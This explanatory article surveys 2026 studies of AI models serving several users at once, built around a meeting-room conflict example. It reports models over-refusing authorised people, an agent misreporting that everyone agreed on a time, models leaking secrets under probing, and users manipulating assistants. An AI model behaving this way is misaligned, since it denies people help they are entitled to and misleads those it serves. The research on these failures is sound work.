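In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in three kinds of simulated office scenario. Chat software usually gives a model a single slot for "the user", so the researchers put everyone's messages into that slot with names attached.

In the instruction scenarios, two to ten users with stated levels of authority made requests, and the model was supposed to follow the higher-ranking person when requests conflicted. In the access scenarios, it guarded confidential information, such as salary data, while people without permission tried to talk it into disclosing some. In the scheduling scenarios, it had to find a meeting time that suited every required attendee. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the strongest models and the weakest one.

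| Model | Choosing which instructions to follow (F1) | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets from unauthorised people | Giving authorised people what they asked for | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
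| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed a secret, but it withheld information from about four in ten people who were entitled to it. Several models protected secrets less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

Scheduling was the hardest task. In a follow-up with four older models, the researchers kept the calendars the same but let one organiser speak for the whole group, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping track of several speakers, though an organiser who answers only from calendars is also easier to deal with than people who negotiate.

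Yang and colleagues conclude that conflicts between users make models worse at carrying out instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, met 86% of the requirements when users agreed and 62% when they didn't. But when the researchers left only a top-ranking user in the conflict tasks, only two of four models clearly improved, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse. Some of the conflict tasks may just have been harder, even without the conflict.

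### Whether the pushier colleague wins

Developers mostly train models to satisfy one user at a time, so models don't learn to weigh one person against another. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may therefore favour assertive wording, roles that appear often, or whichever account dominates the conversation. If so, Omar could get the room by writing "I need it, no discussion" or by asking five times.

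This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because none varies how forcefully or how often someone speaks while keeping the conflicting instructions the same. Pressuring the model made little difference in the access scenarios. In another test, the researchers gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles. Three of four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 64%, which suggests some deference to senior titles but isn't evidence about tone. In one scheduling transcript, Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30 just after a required attendee had said that this was impossible. Four of the six participants had accepted the time, so the model may have followed the majority, or it may just have finished too soon.

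The order of instructions has a clearer effect. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models the same conflicting instructions in different positions. When two instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first, depending on the model. When they came in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. Whether an assistant follows Nadia's request or Omar's could therefore depend on whether the software puts both in one message. Someone who repeats a request is also more likely to have it in whichever position the model favours, which could make the model appear to prefer people who speak often.

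The instructions in that study came from sources such as an operator's policy, a user and a saved note, rather than from several people. Laddha and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that phrases such as "CEO requires" influence models more than placing an instruction in the slot reserved for the system's operator. In their own tests, at most 2.9% of the replies that obeyed an instruction mentioned the conflict or hedged. An assistant that behaved this way might not tell Nadia that she had lost the room, and she might find out only when she saw Omar using it.

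A driver who cuts off a robotaxi risks a crash, but Omar risks little more than his colleagues' goodwill by pushing the assistant. A robotaxi that yields delays its own passenger, while an assistant that yields to Omar gives up Nadia's hour, and she may not be in the conversation to object.

### Staying loyal under pressure

Suppose instead that Nadia has her own assistant, which negotiates with Omar for her. She would settle for half an hour but has told the assistant not to say so. Omar asks the assistant how short a slot she would accept.

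Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested how 13 models act for one person while dealing with others. In one scenario, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The seller is eager to sell and would accept $12,000, but wants both facts kept secret. Another language model plays the buyer and can probe, flatter or invent deadlines. The agent fails if it reveals a secret in conversation or in a document, gives way under pressure, or hints that the seller is eager. It also fails if it refuses reasonable requests from the person it represents, so it can't get a good score by refusing everything. In other scenarios, the agent must keep a third party's information confidential.

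The main comparison used 36 of the test's 75 scenarios, with three versions of the agent's instructions and five runs of each combination. Nine models failed in less than 20% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5 mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The three worst models wrongly refused a request in 67% of runs and leaked a secret in 3%. The nine best wrongly refused in 14% and leaked in 12%.

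Li and Shi also wrote a loyalty prompt, which includes an instruction to treat the other party as an unverified stranger. In a single set of runs, Claude Sonnet failed 19% of the time without the prompt and 22% with it, although Li and Shi credit the prompt with holding the model's failure rate to about 19%. The prompt roughly halved Qwen3-32B's failures, from 25% to 12%, but raised GPT-5 mini's from 44% to 76%. Sometimes an agent mistook its own principal for the stranger and refused a request. Tagging each message to show whom the agent was talking to cut these mistaken refusals from 9 in 12 cases to 3 in 12.

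Human negotiators may pressure an agent in ways that a language model doesn't try, so failure rates could be higher in practice. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills for people, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

A shared assistant can't be loyal in this way, because Omar is its principal too. If it hides from Omar that Nadia would settle for half an hour, he may lose the room needlessly. If it tells him, she will regret confiding in it.

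### People who never asked for anything

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. It identifies 118 risks and counts 123 people involved, 23 of whom had never used the assistant themselves.

Meeting recorders and wearable devices pick up the voices of people nearby. An agent with access to someone's messages, email and calendar can combine details from them to infer something sensitive about a friend. In one case, an impostor got an agent to broadcast false claims about another person. The meeting-room assistant could harm the candidate without anyone intending it. It might read Omar's email to judge how urgent his request was, then put her name in the shared calendar, where the whole team could see that she was applying. She couldn't object,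 because she wouldn't know about the assistant.

Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risks. They had only proposed responses to another 70, and the remaining 16 had none. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how often people come to harm, and 24 of the risks are supported by argument without new evidence. The measures that protect bystanders mostly limit what an assistant records, for example by filtering out other people's voices.

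### Why people exaggerate

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models an assistant that tries to benefit several people without knowing beforehand what each of them wants. It infers their preferences from what they do, combines them by some rule, and acts. The rule might maximise the sum of everyone's benefits, or the benefit of whoever gets least.

Suppose Nadia and Omar value the possible outcomes as follows.

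| Outcome | Value to Nadia | Value to Omar | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia gets the hour | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Each gets half an hour | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Omar gets the hour | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Both rules split the hour here. If the full hour were worth 9 to Nadia and half an hour only 1, the rule that maximizes the sum would give her the whole hour, while the other would still split it.

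With the values in the table, Nadia can exploit the sum rule by exaggerating. If she makes the assistant believe that the full hour is worth 10 to her and half an hour is worth nothing, the three sums become 10, 4 and 6, and she gets the room. Omar has the same incentive. If both exaggerate, the two full-hour outcomes tie at 10 and the assistant has to toss a coin. Each then gets 3 on average, less than the 4 each would get if both were honest, but if only one is honest, that person gets nothing.

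Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, use a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 to show that a cleverer rule can't remove this problem in general. Ideally, each person would have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. If people can have any preferences at all, the only rules that guarantee this limit the choice to two outcomes, let one person decide, or pick at random among rules of those kinds.

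Their example of manipulation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from people's tweets. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme messages in large numbers.

The paper's main positive result is that people have less reason to mislead an assistant when it learns from actions that have real consequences for them. Suppose Nadia and Omar book the room by hand for some weeks while the assistant watches, and then it takes over. If either of them makes bookings that don't suit them just to mislead it, they have to live with those bookings. In the model, each person maximises

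β × value of own actions + value of what the assistant then does

where β is how much their own actions matter to them compared with the assistant's. If M is the highest value any outcome can have, and γ is the smallest gap between a person's best option and a worse one, everyone does best by acting honestly when

β > M / γ

In the example, M is 6 and γ is 2, so β must be above 3. Nadia then loses at least 2β, which is more than 6, if she makes a misleading choice, and the assistant's decision is worth at most 6 to her.

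The result assumes that people calculate their interests correctly and that β is high enough for everyone. A message in a group chat takes almost no effort to send, so β is close to zero there. In a simple simulation, one person had reason to be fully honest only when β was above about 100. Lower values can still help. In a vote among three people on three options, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote dishonestly if only the outcome matters to them, but only a ninth do if their own choice matters as much as the outcome.

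People who act honestly also reveal only their first choice. Nadia and Omar would each keep booking full hours, and the assistant would never learn that half an hour is worth 4 to each of them. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people benefit from each option only once, so that they then reveal their second choice.

### Four remedies

An assistant that can't satisfy everyone could follow a stated order of authority, ask the group, take only reversible steps, or decline to choose. Each of these can bring back deadlock or let one person dominate.

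| Remedy | What it does with the room | Deadlock returns if | One person dominates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of authority | Gives it to the higher-ranking colleague | Both have the same rank | One of them always ranks higher |
| Asking the group | Waits for Nadia and Omar to agree | They disagree or one doesn't reply | It follows whoever replies first or most often |
| Reversible steps only | Holds the hour provisionally | Nobody confirms before Thursday | The hold is in one person's name |
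| Declining to choose | Leaves the calendar as it is | The room was free | One of them already had the booking |

**Order of authority.** *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) enforces the ranking of users with ordinary code outside the language model. On scenarios from Yang and colleagues' test, this kept secrets safe and improved instruction following by up to 48.9 percentage points. Those scenarios treat obeying the ranking as the right answer, so the result can't show that the ranking is fair. If Nadia ranks higher, she gets the room even if she barely needs it, and Omar has to move every time. If they rank equally, the method's formula requires the assistant to satisfy both of their essential goals, which is impossible with one room.

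Yang and colleagues warn that relying on seniority could entrench existing power, and would instead base authority on ownership, delegation or consent. For example, the team could decide that client meetings come first, but then Nadia would have a reason to call every meeting a client meeting. The assistant would have to check such claims, much as a robotaxi has to check who is directing traffic.

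**Asking the group.** *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents working for different people announce their plans before acting and discuss any overlap. In one demonstration, three agents planned a family trip. The mother's agent proposed a boutique guesthouse on a day when the father's proposed camping, and they settled on the guesthouse that day and camping the next. Compromise is easier when there are several days to share. Agents playing a role also lose nothing by giving way, whereas Nadia and Omar may both insist on the full hour. Chen and colleagues note that an assistant can burden people by often asking them for input.

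**Reversible steps.** The assistant can hold the hour without sending invitations while it waits for an answer. But undoing a step may not undo its effects on other people. If Omar mentions the provisional time to the candidate, she may turn down another appointment. A hold in Nadia's name also becomes her booking if nobody acts, so the calendar should show the hour as undecided.

**Declining to choose.** In Qian and colleagues' system, if nobody resolves a conflict by a deadline, the software blocks all changes to whatever is in dispute. This stops two programming agents from overwriting each other's work, and the code will still be there next week. Blocking works less well when two people need a room for the same hour on Thursday, because the hour will pass. If the room was free, it stays empty. If Omar had already booked it, blocking changes gives it to him. The system also lets a designated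 person decide, but only if that person acts in time.

The assistant could combine these remedies by holding the hour in neither person's name, asking them both, and saying in advance that it will toss a coin on Wednesday to decide whose choice counts if they haven't agreed. Exaggerating wouldn't change the odds, since this is one of the lotteries that Gibbard's theorem allows. With the values above, each would get 3 on average from the coin toss and 4 from splitting the hour, so both would have a reason to agree to the split. But those values leave out the candidate, who may prefer a full hour on Friday to half an hour on Thursday, so Omar should ask her before he accepts.
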